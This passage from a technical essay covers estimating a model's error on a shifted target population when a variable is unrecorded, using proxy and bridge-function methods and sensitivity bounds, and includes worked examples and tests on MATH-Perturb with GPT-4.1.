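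They also offer a proof that adding any informative column reduces conditional shift. The proof assumes that a column is less informative about the label once the population is known, which is usually but not always true. In the earlier example of two hospitals whose rates of drug abuse reversed, half of all notes were positive in both populations, so there is no conditional shift without the hospital column. Adding that column creates conditional shift, because the positive rate at hospital A falls from 80% to 20%. More columns will probably help when they carry information about what changed, but a column whose own link to the label is unstable can increase the shift.

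### Adding background knowledge about the place

When nobody can record the missing variable, general knowledge about the target might stand in for it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, using three prediction tasks from American census data: whether someone earns over $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. They trained on each of 51 states or territories and tested on each of the other 50, which gave 2,550 pairs per task, or 7,650 in all. Using DISDE, they attributed most of the performance loss between states to conditional shift.

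Zeng and colleagues wrote each row as a sentence ("The [feature name] is [value]"), used a language model to convert it to 4,096 numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. In some versions they added a second set of numbers representing a text about the state, either Wikipedia's description of its economy or background written by GPT-4.

On the 500 pairs with the most conditional shift, the embeddings alone raised the F1 score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for moving house, but lowered it for health insurance, compared with the same kind of network trained on the original columns. Adding text about the state improved predictions for income and worsened them for moving house.

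The inconsistency is not surprising. The language model computes a row's embedding from that row alone, so it cannot supply a person's missing education. The text about the state could in principle add new information, but each network was trained on a single state, so the text was the same in every training case. The network therefore could not learn from its training data how a different economy should change its predictions.

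Zeng and colleagues got better results by continuing to train the network on 32 labelled cases from the target state. For health insurance, this raised the F1 score by 5.4 points on the worst 500 pairs and by 1.2 points on average over all 2,550. The network then beat XGBoost by 2.2 points on the worst pairs. Adding text from Wikipedia raised the health insurance average by another 1.4 points, but still reduced performance for moving house. Even the versions without this extra training had used 32 other target labels to choose their settings, so none of the results measures performance without target labels.

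Zeng and colleagues also compared ways to use 64 labels. Using half for training and half for choosing settings worked better than using all 64 for choosing settings in two of the three tasks, and made little difference in the third, income. An evaluator would also need to hold some labels back, because cases used to train or select a model cannot give an unbiased estimate of its performance.

### Proxies for a variable nobody recorded

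Adding a proxy as another column removes only part of the bias. A family of causal inference methods makes better use of the proxy by working out how it relates to the missing variable. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, use these methods to build predictors for a target population without labels. The same algebra can be applied to the loss of a fixed model, as an example with two source populations shows.

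Suppose an employment model is wrong about 40% of graduates and 20% of other people. The data don't record who is a graduate, but they do record who filled in the census form online, which 80% of graduates and 30% of others did.

| Population | Graduates (not recorded) | Forms filled in online | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 20% | 40% | 24% |
| Source B | 50% | 55% | 30% |
| Target | 70% | 65% | 34% (unknown to the evaluator) |

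Reweighting source A by online forms gives an estimate of 25.7%, barely better than the unadjusted 24%. The adjustment helps little because most online forms in source A come from non-graduates, while most in the target come from graduates.

Comparing the two sources gives a better estimate. From A to B, the share of online forms rises by 15 points and the error rate by 6, so the error rate is 8% plus 0.4 times the share of online forms. For the target, where 65% of forms are online, this gives the correct error rate of 34%.

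The line works because of what Tsai and colleagues call a bridge function. Let V be the proxy. The bridge *b* assigns a number to each value of V so that, for every value of U, the average of those numbers equals the expected loss:

$$\sum_v b(v)\,P(v \mid u) = E[\ell \mid u]$$

Here *b* is 48% for an online form and 8% for a paper one. For graduates the average is 0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 8% = 40%, and for others it is 0.3 × 48% + 0.7 × 8% = 20%. Averaging over the target's unknown mix of graduates and others then gives

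$$L = \sum_u Q(u)\,E[\ell \mid u] = \sum_u Q(u)\sum_v b(v)\,P(v \mid u) = \sum_v b(v)\,Q(v)$$

U no longer appears, so the evaluator needs the bridge, which is estimated from the sources, and the distribution of the proxy in the target, which can be estimated without labels. Tsai and colleagues apply the same method separately at each value of the features, using the label in place of the loss.

The method rests on these assumptions:

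- Only the distribution of U differs between populations. Given U, the features, the label and the proxy behave the same everywhere. Tsai and colleagues call this latent shift.
- The proxy is related to the features and the label only through U.
- Every value of U found in the target also occurs in the source data.
- The proxy and the sources are varied enough. If U has three values, the evaluator needs a proxy with at least three values and at least three source populations, and their mixes of U must not be redundant.

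The proxy may well be unstable. If everyone in the target were 10 points more likely to use the online form, 75% of forms would be online and the estimate would be 38% instead of 34%. Weak proxies magnify such errors. With the rates above, a one-point error in the share of online forms moves the estimate by 0.4 points. If 55% of graduates and 45% of others used the online form, the same error would move it by 2 points.

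Tsai and colleagues show that one source population is enough if the data from both the source and the target also include a "concept", a variable through which the features affect the label. In their example, X is a knee X-ray, the concepts are clinical features visible in it, and the proxies come from the patient's history. Earlier work by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues needed the proxy and the concept only in the source, but it required U to take a known number of discrete values.

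If U is continuous and there are no concepts, no finite number of source populations is enough in general. Tsai and colleagues construct a case in which the bridge fits every source perfectly but fails on a new population. They expect the error to shrink with more sources if the relationships are smooth, and in their experiments adaptation still worked with two sources and a continuous U.

Real proxies are often too coarse to distinguish every value of U. In the running example of *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026), an expert gives some drone manufacturers the same quality rating although their quality differs. Rahiminasab and colleagues group the values of U that the proxy cannot separate, and prove that the target predictor is still identifiable if the source populations mix those groups in sufficiently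 different ways. To meet this condition, their algorithm chooses which proxies to pay for. It had lower errors than earlier methods on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including some based on the census.

The proof also assumes that differences relevant to the outcome lie between the groups and not within them. If the proxy cannot separate people with and without a high-school diploma, and the target has a different balance of the two, the prediction can still be wrong. Rahiminasab and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested directly.

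### Labelling some target cases

Labels for a random sample of the target population remove the need for most of these assumptions. Monitoring without labels can't replace them. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) confirmed this for tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables, by swapping the classes in the evaluation data without changing the features. On nine of ten datasets, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, while the score used to detect shift stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift.

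An evaluator with *k* labelled target cases can simply average their losses, or combine them with the loss model and *m* unlabelled target cases:

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat g_s(W_j) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(\ell_i-\hat g_s(W_i)\bigr)$$

This resembles the doubly robust estimate, but the cases in the correction come from the target, so they need no weights. If the loss model was fitted on other data, the estimate is unbiased even when an omitted variable makes that model wrong, because the correction measures the model's error. A loss model that predicts well makes the estimate more precise than the plain average. But the labelled cases must be a random sample of the target, so a bank that checks only the applicants it approved would bring the selection problem back.

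The number of labels needed depends on the size of the error the evaluator wants to detect. In the sarcasm example, where the adjusted estimate was 16% and the true error rate 28%, a plain average over *k* random target labels has a standard error of √(0.28 × 0.72 / *k*). With 32 labels, the number Zeng and colleagues used for adaptation, that is 7.9 points, and a 12-point gap could easily be chance. With 200 labels it is

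$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{200}} \approx 0.032,$$

or 3.2 points. The gap is then almost four standard errors, and a conventional 5% test would reject the estimate of 16% about 98% of the time.

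## Bounding the error from the assumed strength of the omitted variable

An evaluator without target labels cannot measure the omitted-variable bias, but can calculate how large it could be if the omitted variable had a given strength. Chernozhukov and colleagues derived a bound of this kind for causal effects and similar averages, and Lin and colleagues applied it to target performance. The result is a range for the target loss, and its width depends on assumptions about the omitted variable that the evaluator cannot confirm from the data.

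### From the exact formula to a bound

The bias is the covariance between g − g_s and α − α_s. A covariance is a correlation, ρ, times two standard deviations. Both differences average zero, so their standard deviations are the square roots of their mean squares:

$$L-L_s = \rho\,\sqrt{E_P[(g-g_s)^2]}\,\sqrt{E_P[(\alpha-\alpha_s)^2]}$$

Nobody can compute either square root without U. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore compare each mean square with a quantity that the evaluator can estimate:

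$$\sigma^2 = E_P[(\ell-g_s)^2], \qquad \nu^2 = E_P[\alpha_s^2]$$

$$C_Y^2 = \frac{E_P[(g-g_s)^2]}{\sigma^2}, \qquad C_D^2 = \frac{E_P[(\alpha-\alpha_s)^2]}{\nu^2} = \frac{E_P[\alpha^2]-E_P[\alpha_s^2]}{E_P[\alpha_s^2]}$$

The last step works because α_s is the average of α among cases with the same W. Substituting these definitions makes the bias exactly ρ C_Y C_D σ ν. If the evaluator replaces the unknown factors with upper limits, the equation becomes a bound:

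$$|L-L_s| \le |\rho|\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

| Factor | What it measures | Possible values | Estimable from the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error of the loss model on source cases | 0 or more | Yes |
| ν | Size of the visible difference between the populations | 1 or more | Yes |
| C_Y | How much of the unexplained variation in loss U accounts for | 0 to 1 | No |
| C_D | How much U adds to the difference between the populations | 0 or more, with no upper limit | No |
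| ρ | Whether cases that are harder than W suggests are also more common in the target than W suggests | −1 to 1 | No |

The target loss then lies within |ρ| C_Y C_D σ ν of L_s. For an error rate, the evaluator should cut the range off at 0 and 100%.

In their 2026 paper, Lin and colleagues define ρ as the squared correlation and then square it again in the bound, so two of their formulas need correcting before use. With a correlation of 0.5, their definition gives ρ = 0.25, and the supposed bound is half the actual bias. In their 2022 working paper, Chernozhukov and colleagues write ρ² for the squared correlation, so ρ is the correlation itself, as it is here. The two definitions give the same bound if the evaluator assumes a correlation of 1.

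An evaluator can compute the worst case as the short estimate plus the bound, L_s + |ρ| C_Y C_D σ ν. Lin and colleagues print it as the long doubly robust loss plus the bound, but the long loss is the true target loss, which the evaluator does not know.

### The five factors in the sarcasm example

In the earlier example with reviews of equal length, the estimated error rate was 16% and the true one 28%. The classifier erred on 10% of plain reviews and 40% of sarcastic ones, and the share of sarcastic reviews rose from 20% to 60%. The factors are:

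- **σ² = 0.1344.** The loss is 0 or 1 and the loss model predicts 0.16 for every review, so the mean squared error is 0.16 × 0.84.
- **ν² = 1.** The evaluator sees no difference between the populations, so every review has a weight of 1.
- **C_Y² ≈ 0.107.** The mean square of g − g_s is 0.8 × 0.06² + 0.2 × 0.24² = 0.0144, which is 10.7% of 0.1344.
- **C_D² = 1.** The long density ratio has a mean square of 2 and the short one a mean square of 1.
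- **ρ = 1.** Sarcastic reviews are both harder and more common in the target than the evaluator expects.

Multiplying them gives

$$1 \times \sqrt{0.107} \times 1 \times \sqrt{0.1344} \times 1 = 0.12,$$

or 12 points, exactly the size of the bias. An evaluator who assumed these strengths would report a range from 4% to 28%, with the true error rate at the upper end.

C_Y² has a direct interpretation. The loss model's mean squared error has two parts:

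$$E_P[(\ell-g_s)^2] = E_P[(g-g_s)^2] + E_P[(\ell-g)^2]$$

Knowing U would remove the first part of the variation, while the second part is noise that would remain. C_Y² is the first part's share of the total. When the loss is 0 or 1, most of the variation is usually noise. Here sarcasm quadruples the error rate but explains only about a tenth of the variation, so a small C_Y² may still matter.

C_D² compares the hidden difference between the populations with the visible one. The mean square of a density ratio, minus 1, is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. C_D² is the divergence that U adds, divided by the mean square of the short ratio. C_D² has no upper limit because a type of case can be arbitrarily rare in the source and still common in the target. If 1% of source reviews were sarcastic instead of 20%, C_D² would be about 35 instead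 of 1.

The two strengths are also linked. If only 1% of source reviews are sarcastic, C_Y² falls to about 0.01 because so few are affected, and the estimate would be 10.3%, almost 18 points too low. A variable that explains 1% of the variation in source losses can therefore cause a very large error if it is much more common in the target. Chernozhukov and colleagues also express the second strength as C_D² / (1 + C_D²), which runs from 0 to 1. This is the share of the long ratio's mean square that the short ratio misses, and it rises from 50% in the original example to 97% in this one.

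A limit on C_D is enough to bound the bias because C_Y cannot exceed 1, but a limit on C_Y alone is not enough, even though an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

When U has two values and W has only one, ρ is always 1 or −1 (unless the bias is zero), because g − g_s and α − α_s are both straight-line functions of U. In general, ρ can be anywhere from −1 to 1. In the earlier example of toy and book reviews, the biases of 12 points in opposite directions cancelled, so ρ was 0. If the source also has equal numbers of toys and books, the other four factors give a bound of 12.2 points, so the cautious choice of |ρ| = 1 would allow for an error of that size when the actual error is zero.

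In a partly linear regression model with normally distributed errors of constant variance, Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an omitted variable for every combination of strengths below their maximum, so the range cannot be narrowed without further assumptions. In other cases the observed data rule out some combinations, so the range could be narrower.

### Estimating the bound

The evaluator needs estimates of L_s, σ and ν, all of which depend on the fitted loss model and density ratio. Chernozhukov and colleagues fit such models on one part of the data and apply them to another, so that overfitting does not make the errors look too small. For target performance, the procedure is:

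1. Split the source and target cases into, say, five parts.
2. Fit the loss model and the density ratio on four parts and apply them to the fifth. Repeat until every case has predictions from models that did not see it.
3. Compute the doubly robust estimate of L_s from these predictions.
4. Estimate σ² as the average squared difference between the actual and predicted losses of the source cases.
5. Estimate ν² from both samples:

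$$\hat\nu^2 = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat\alpha_s(W_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\alpha_s(W_i)^2$$

6. Choose limits for |ρ|, C_Y and C_D, and add and subtract the resulting bound.

Step 5 could simply average the squared weights over the source. The longer formula is less sensitive to mistakes in the density ratio. Averaging α_s over the target gives the same result as averaging α_s² over the source, so with the correct ratio the formula returns 2ν² − ν² = ν². With an estimated ratio fitted on other data, its expected value is

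$$\nu^2 - E_P\bigl[(\hat\alpha_s-\alpha_s)^2\bigr]$$

Small errors in the density ratio have little effect on the estimate of ν² because they enter only as squares. Large errors can push the estimate below 1 or even below zero, although the true ν² is at least 1. An estimate below 1 is a sign that the density ratio is unreliable, often because the populations barely overlap.

The ends of the range are estimates too, so they need confidence limits. Write k for |ρ| C_Y C_D, and let ψ_L, ψ_σ and ψ_ν be one case's influence on the estimates of L_s, σ² and ν². The case's influence on the upper end of the range is

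$$\psi_L + \frac{k}{2\sigma\nu}\bigl(\nu^2\psi_\sigma + \sigma^2\psi_\nu\bigr)$$

The variance of this quantity gives the standard error. With separate source and target samples, the evaluator computes the variance within each sample, divides it by that sample's size and adds the two results. The usual large-sample theory applies if the errors of the loss model and the density ratio shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size, which many machine-learning methods can achieve.

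Suppose the source in the sarcasm example has 1,000 reviews, and the evaluator knows that α_s is 1. The standard error is 1.2 points for the estimate of 16% and 1.5 points for the upper end of 28%. A one-sided 95% limit adds 1.645 standard errors to the upper end, which gives 30.5%. More data would bring the limit closer to 28%, but would not correct a wrong assumption about the strength of U.

### How strong the omitted variable would have to be

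An evaluator can also start from a decision and calculate how strong the omitted variable would have to be to change it. Suppose a company will use the review classifier only if its error rate on the target is below 25%. The estimate of 16% is 9 points below that limit. With σν = 0.367, the bias could be that large only if the product |ρ| C_Y C_D were at least 0.09 / 0.367 = 0.245.

Chernozhukov and colleagues summarise this as a "robustness value", a percentage *r*. An omitted variable cannot overturn the conclusion if it accounts for less than *r* of both the unexplained variation in the outcome and the long ratio's mean square. When both shares equal *r* and |ρ| = 1, C_Y C_D is r / √(1 − r). Setting this equal to 0.245 gives *r* = 22%.

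Sarcasm has one share below the robustness value (10.7%) and one above it (50%), and its product of 0.327 is enough to push the error rate past 25%. The robustness value therefore rules out only variables with both shares below it. For the rest, the evaluator has to consider the two shares together.

### A variant in which the loss model predicts the label

The general method needs a model of the loss, which can be awkward to fit when the loss is a complicated function of the evaluated model's output. Lin and colleagues describe an alternative for the losses used in generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Up to a term that depends only on the label, these losses have the form

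$$\ell = b(\eta) - Y\eta,$$

where η is the evaluated model's output and *b* is a known function.

| Task | Output η | b(η) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Predicted value | η² / 2 |
| Yes/no classification | Predicted log-odds | log(1 + e^η) |
| Several classes | One score per class | Log of the sum of e^η over the classes |
| Text generation | One score per possible token at each step | The same, added up over the steps |

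A token is a word or part of a word. In text generation, the label at each step is the token that actually comes next. When there are several scores, Yη is the score of the correct class or token.

Averaging b(η) over the target requires no labels. The only unknown is the target average of Yη, so g can predict the label instead of the loss. The model's output moves into the weight:

$$g_s(W) = E_P[Y \mid W], \qquad \alpha_s(W) = \frac{q(W)}{p(W)}\,\eta$$

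The doubly robust estimate becomes

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[b(\eta_j)-\eta_j\,\hat g_s(W_j)\bigr] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\alpha_s(W_i)\bigl(Y_i-\hat g_s(W_i)\bigr)$$

The bound has the same form as before, but σ² is now the mean squared error in predicting the label and ν² is the mean square of the new weight. Lin and colleagues omit the square on the weight in this version. The covariance has a minus sign because the label does, but the sign does not affect the size of the bound.

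Suppose a model gives every review an 80% probability of being positive, so η = log 4 ≈ 1.39. In both populations, 90% of plain reviews and 40% of sarcastic ones are positive. The share of sarcastic reviews rises from 20% in the first population to 60% in the second, so the share of positive reviews falls from 80% to 60%. The average loss is log 5 minus 1.39 times the positive share, so it rises from 0.50 to 0.78. In the bound, σ is 0.4, ν is 1.39, C_Y is 0.5, and C_D and |ρ| are both 1. Their product is 0.28, which is again the exact bias.

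The weight depends on the model's confidence. If the model assigned every review a probability of 0.5, η would be 0 and the loss would be log 2 whatever the label, so no omitted variable could change it. A more confident model's loss can rise more when the labels shift. C_Y and C_D also have different meanings here, so an evaluator cannot reuse values chosen for the general method.

The variant requires only the average label given W and U to be the same in both populations, which is a weaker condition than before. But it leaves out the part of the loss that depends only on the label, which Lin and colleagues drop because it does not affect which model has the lowest loss. This term is zero for classification and text generation, but for regression it is half the squared label, and its average can change between populations. In the first section's example, the label averaged 5, the model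 predicted 5, and the label's variance rose from 1 to 4. The variant's average loss is 12.5 − 25 = −12.5 in both populations, although the mean squared error quadrupled. So for regression, the variant can compare models on the target but cannot by itself estimate their squared error.

It also requires η to be a function of W. If the encoder used for the adjustment omits information that the evaluated model uses, the evaluator can add the model's output to the observed features.

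### The earlier use for causal effects of text

In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025) had already applied the bound to a causal question about text. They asked how much one attribute of a text, such as internet slang, changes readers' responses when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it. The omitted variables are whatever the numerical representation of the rest of the text leaves out. They fixed ρ at 1 and called σ² "fidelity" and ν² "overlap". Smaller values are better for both.

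A more detailed representation usually lowers σ² because it predicts the outcome better, but raises ν² because the weights become more extreme. Lin and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews, using artificial outcomes that they generated from ten word categories so that they knew the true effects. As they increased the number of categories in the representation from two to nine, σ² fell, ν² rose and the estimates moved towards the true effects.

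The researchers also used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the reference. The sentence encoder MPNet gave a much larger ν² than any other representation. Compressing its output to 200 numbers improved overlap and left fidelity about the same. A few representations gave slightly negative estimates of ν², which they attributed to noise.

Researchers have compared representations by dividing the estimated effect by σν. A high ratio means that the omitted variables would need to be strong to reverse the effect's sign. Comparing encoders for performance evaluation takes more than σν, because the bound also depends on C_Y and C_D. An encoder that misses sarcasm hides the shift, which gives it the lowest possible ν but also a larger C_D. An evaluator who assumes the same C_Y and C_D for every encoder may therefore prefer a crude one.

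### Choosing plausible strengths by benchmarking

Few people have intuitions about C_Y or C_D. With benchmarking, the evaluator instead judges whether the omitted variable could matter as much as an observed one. The evaluator hides an observed variable, treats the remaining features as the short set and all the features as the long set, and computes the C_Y and C_D that the hidden variable would have had.

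In the first section's example, the error rate is 10% for short reviews and 30% for long ones. Long reviews make up 20% of the source and 60% of the target.

| | Length hidden | Length used |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated target error | 14% | 22% |
| σ² | 0.1204 | 0.1140 |
| ν² | 1 | 2 |

Using length reduces σ² by 5.3%, so length's C_Y² is 0.053. Using it also raises ν² from 1 to 2, so its C_D² is 1. The product C_Y C_D is 0.23.

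Now suppose the evaluator adjusts for length but worries about another omitted variable. After this adjustment, σν is √(0.114 × 2) = 0.477. An omitted variable as strong as length could change the estimate by up to 0.23 × 0.477, or 11 percentage points, so the error rate would be between 11% and 33%. For a variable with half the C_Y² and half the C_D² of length, the limit is 5.5 percentage points.

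Lin and colleagues suggest two ways to create the comparison for text. An evaluator who uses a simple representation, such as counts of words in fixed categories, can treat a richer encoder as the long version. If no richer encoder is available, the evaluator can create a short version by deleting features from the existing one. In the Reddit study, they deleted word categories such as "exercise" and "healing", and separately masked the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" in the posts. Masking removed much more explanatory power than deleting categories, but the estimated effect stayed positive even after allowing for omissions of that strength. This is limited reassurance, because the confidence intervals of all their estimates on these data already included zero.

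In an example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, the conclusion depends on the choice of benchmark. They estimated that eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, raises a person's net financial assets by about $9,000. Unrecorded characteristics of employers, such as whether they add to their workers' contributions, might explain part of this increase. If those characteristics were as strong as having an individual retirement account or two earners in the family, the effect would remain positive. If they were as strong as income, they could overturn that finding, but at a quarter of that strength they could not. The researchers consider the income scenario implausible because people chose jobs mainly for the salary.

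They also reached a similar bound without a benchmark. Based on the largest contribution that employers typically match, they reasoned that the characteristics might explain about 4% of the unexplained variation in assets and 3% of the unexplained variation in eligibility, which would limit the bias to about $4,200. Benchmarking can also inform the choice of ρ. None of the observed variables had a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value, and using 0.5 instead of 1 halves the bound.

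In another example, benchmarking gives reason to doubt the estimate. In a 2022 working paper, Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated how much petrol consumption falls when prices rise. If omitted variables explained only 1% or 2% of the remaining variation in price and consumption, the data would be consistent with both no response and a very strong one. The survey recorded income only in broad brackets, yet even these explained about 15% of the remaining variation in price and 7% of that in consumption. The missing detail about income could plausibly explain another 1% or 2%.

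### What benchmarks can miss

The main objection to benchmarking is that observed variables may be a poor guide to unobserved ones. Suppose the omitted variable in the length example is sarcasm, which as before makes the estimate 12 points too low at either length. The estimated error rate is 22%, so the true rate is 34%. This exceeds the upper bound of 33% from the benchmark based on length, even with |ρ| set to 1. Sarcasm's C_Y² is 0.126, more than twice that of length, and the evaluator could not have inferred this from the data on length.

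Hiding one variable can also understate its importance if the others carry the same information. An evaluator who hides the word count but keeps the number of sentences will find that σ² and ν² hardly change, and may conclude that length is unimportant. Hiding all the related features together is safer, but this is harder with text encoders, which spread the same information over hundreds of numbers.

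A benchmark from a richer encoder accounts only for variables that are in the text, and a benchmark based on one variable does not account for the combined effect of several omitted variables.

The comparison therefore needs a justification from outside the data, such as the claim that salary matters more than other features of a job. For a text classifier, the justification might come from an earlier deployment where someone labelled a sample and measured the adjusted estimate's error. But if the target contains values of U that never occur in the source, as when every label follows a new definition of hate speech, no finite C_D is large enough and the bound does not apply.

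## Tests of the bounds on language models

Lin and colleagues tested the bound on four text datasets. One consisted of mathematics problems for which they knew the correct answers in both the source and the target, so they could compare the bound with the true performance. On the other three, they trained models to minimize the bound and then measured their performance on the target.

| Texts | Source | Target | Label | Information that may be missing |
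|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | MATH | Simple and hard versions of MATH-Perturb | Correct answer | The reasoning a problem requires |
| Amazon reviews | Musical instruments | Office products | Artificial score | Features that the researchers hid |
| EmoBank sentences | High intended positivity | Low intended positivity | Positivity as annotators perceived it | The writer's intention |
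| Online comments | Reddit | Gab | Hate speech or not | Whatever affects both where people post and what they post |

### How MATH-Perturb alters its problems

MATH is a collection of problems from American high-school competitions. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 problems from its hardest level, and twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each, one simple and one hard. The students changed as little of the wording as possible but always changed the answer. The original method still solves the simple version, which usually differs only in its numbers, but fails on the hard version, which needs more advanced mathematics.

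In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three of them, chosen at random, sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes came from treating it as the original problem.

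| Accuracy (%) | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard versions than on the originals, by 5 to 32 points. The drops on the simple versions were smaller and came mainly from problems in MATH's training set. The extreme case was MetaMath, which had apparently memorised particular problems, since its accuracy fell from 32% to 7% on problems from the training set but rose from 5% to 8% on those from the test set.

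The drops on the hard versions have at least two causes. The mathematics is harder, and models sometimes apply the old method where it no longer works. After inspecting 20 errors, Huang and colleagues attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to misapplying the old method, though these figures are rough because the sample was so small. They also showed models the original problem and its solution first. With this help, o1-mini solved 24 hard problems it had previously failed, but failed 24 it had previously solved.

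These models date from 2024, and newer ones get nearly perfect scores on the source benchmark. On Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a selection of MATH problems, the best score in January 2026 was 96.4%, by Gemini 3 Pro. Rewording problems now has little effect on strong models' scores. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), it lowered GPT-5's average accuracy by 0.8 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 0.2, though one small open model lost 9.6 points. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes another benchmark, in which the leading models were largely resilient to 13 textual changes to competition problems. Rewrites that made problems harder had more effect. *RIDE* (2025) trained a model to write them and reports that they lowered the scores of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. For current models, the gap between MATH and the hard versions is probably smaller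 than it was for GPT-4.1, and difficulty probably accounts for more of it.

The evaluator's job is also harder when a model scores nearly perfectly on the source problems. If the model gets only 4% of them wrong, the loss model has very few errors from which to learn what makes a problem hard.

### GPT-4.1 on the altered problems

Lin and colleagues chose to evaluate GPT-4.1 because they expected it to have seen MATH in training but not MATH-Perturb. They fitted the loss model and the density ratio with six representations of the problems. LIWC and Empath count words in fixed categories. BERT, RoBERTa and MiniLM are older neural encoders, and the sixth representation was GPT-4.1 itself.

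They then added a margin, *k*σν, to the doubly robust estimate, where *k* is again the assumed product |ρ| C_Y C_D. They raised *k* until the sum reached the true target loss, and did the same with a confidence limit for the sum. The two values of *k* gave a range for the strength of the omitted variables.

The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic on both versions, and more so on the hard one. The implied strength was much larger for the hard version than for the simple one with every representation. Lin and colleagues had expected this because the simple version changes mostly surface details, which even a crude encoder can capture. The ranges were similar across representations for the simple version but differed for the hard one, where GPT-4.1's range was the narrowest and had the lowest upper end.

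Lin and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4.1 recognised a difference that the other models missed. Its ν² was much larger on the hard version, while most of the others had values close to the minimum of 1. They propose using the implied strength to find out whether a model has learned a concept, such as the logic that separates the hard problems from MATH, without designing a special test for it.

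The small gap on the simple version is uncertain, partly because an accuracy of 80% on 279 problems has a standard error of 2.4 points. The gap also depends on which source problems were used for comparison. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) notes that the release of MATH-Perturb does not explicitly include the 279 originals. If the source was MATH as a whole, it also contained easier problems, so even the simple version would be harder on average.

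### What the implied strength can establish

In the mathematics experiment, Lin and colleagues tuned the assumed strength of the omitted variable to match the known result. This match does not validate the bound, because when an estimate is too low, a wide enough margin will reach the true loss whether the error came from an omitted variable, a badly fitted loss model or chance. They claim that the bound gives a more accurate picture if the evaluator picks plausible strengths, for example by benchmarking. Testing that claim would require fixing the strength before looking at the target labels, then counting how often the resulting range contains the true loss across many models and targets.

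The implied strength is also less than a measurement of how much the encoder omits. Rearranging the exact formula for the bias gives

$$k = \frac{L-L_s}{\sigma\nu} = \rho\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Apart from sampling error, *k* equals the product of the sensitivity parameters, |ρ| C_Y C_D. Because |ρ| is at most 1, C_Y C_D must be at least as large as *k*. This makes *k* a lower limit on the strength of the omitted variables, although Lin and colleagues call it an upper bound on the sensitivity parameters. In the earlier example of toy and book reviews, where two biases of 12 points cancelled, *k* would be zero even though sarcasm strongly affected the errors.

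Dividing by σ makes the figure hard to compare across evaluated models. Suppose an encoder sees no difference between the original problems and the hard versions, so that ν is 1 and the estimate is simply the accuracy on the originals. Huang and colleagues' scores then give the following values:

| Evaluated model | Error on originals | Error on hard versions | Gap, in points | σ | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
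| o1-mini | 5.7% | 21.5% | 15.8 | 0.232 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 60.6% | 27.6 | 0.470 | 0.59 |

The estimate is much further off for GPT-4o, but the implied strength is greater for o1-mini because o1-mini rarely errs on the source and so has a small σ.

The comparison between encoders, which matters more for Lin and colleagues' conclusion, has a similar problem with ν. Take the sarcasm example again, in which the estimate was 12 points too low, σ was 0.367 and ν was 1, so *k* was 0.33. Now give the evaluator a second encoder that still misses sarcasm but detects emoji. Emoji have no effect on the classifier's errors and no connection with sarcasm, but they appear in 20% of source reviews and 60% of target reviews. The estimate is still 12 points too low and σ is unchanged, but ν² rises to 2. The implied strength falls to

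$$\frac{0.12}{0.367 \times \sqrt{2}} = 0.23$$

The second encoder looks less affected by omitted variables, although it captures no more of what makes a review hard. C_Y and C_D are unchanged, but the correlation ρ has fallen from 1 to 0.71 because emoji add variation to the weights that is unrelated to the errors. This also narrows the range, unless the larger weights increase the standard error enough to offset the narrowing.

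Lin and colleagues' reading has some merit. C_D compares the hidden difference between the populations with the visible one, so an encoder that detects more of the relevant difference should get a lower value. A large ν² means that GPT-4.1's representation separated the hard problems from MATH, but not necessarily by their logic. If GPT-4.1 was trained on MATH, the representation might have separated the two sets by familiarity. In that case, ν² should be about as large on the simple version, whose problems were equally new to the model. A more direct comparison would rank the encoders by how far their doubly robust estimates were from the truth.

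Empath's estimated ν² was large and negative. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign of a severe overlap violation and connect it with Empath's very wide range of implied strengths. They presumably used a corrected formula like the one in the previous section. With such a formula, a negative estimate indicates an unreliable density ratio. Poor overlap can make the ratio unreliable, but so can fitting it on many word categories with only 279 target problems. In either case, Empath's range is not good evidence about omitted variables, because the bound requires the square root of ν².

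### Omission or lack of overlap

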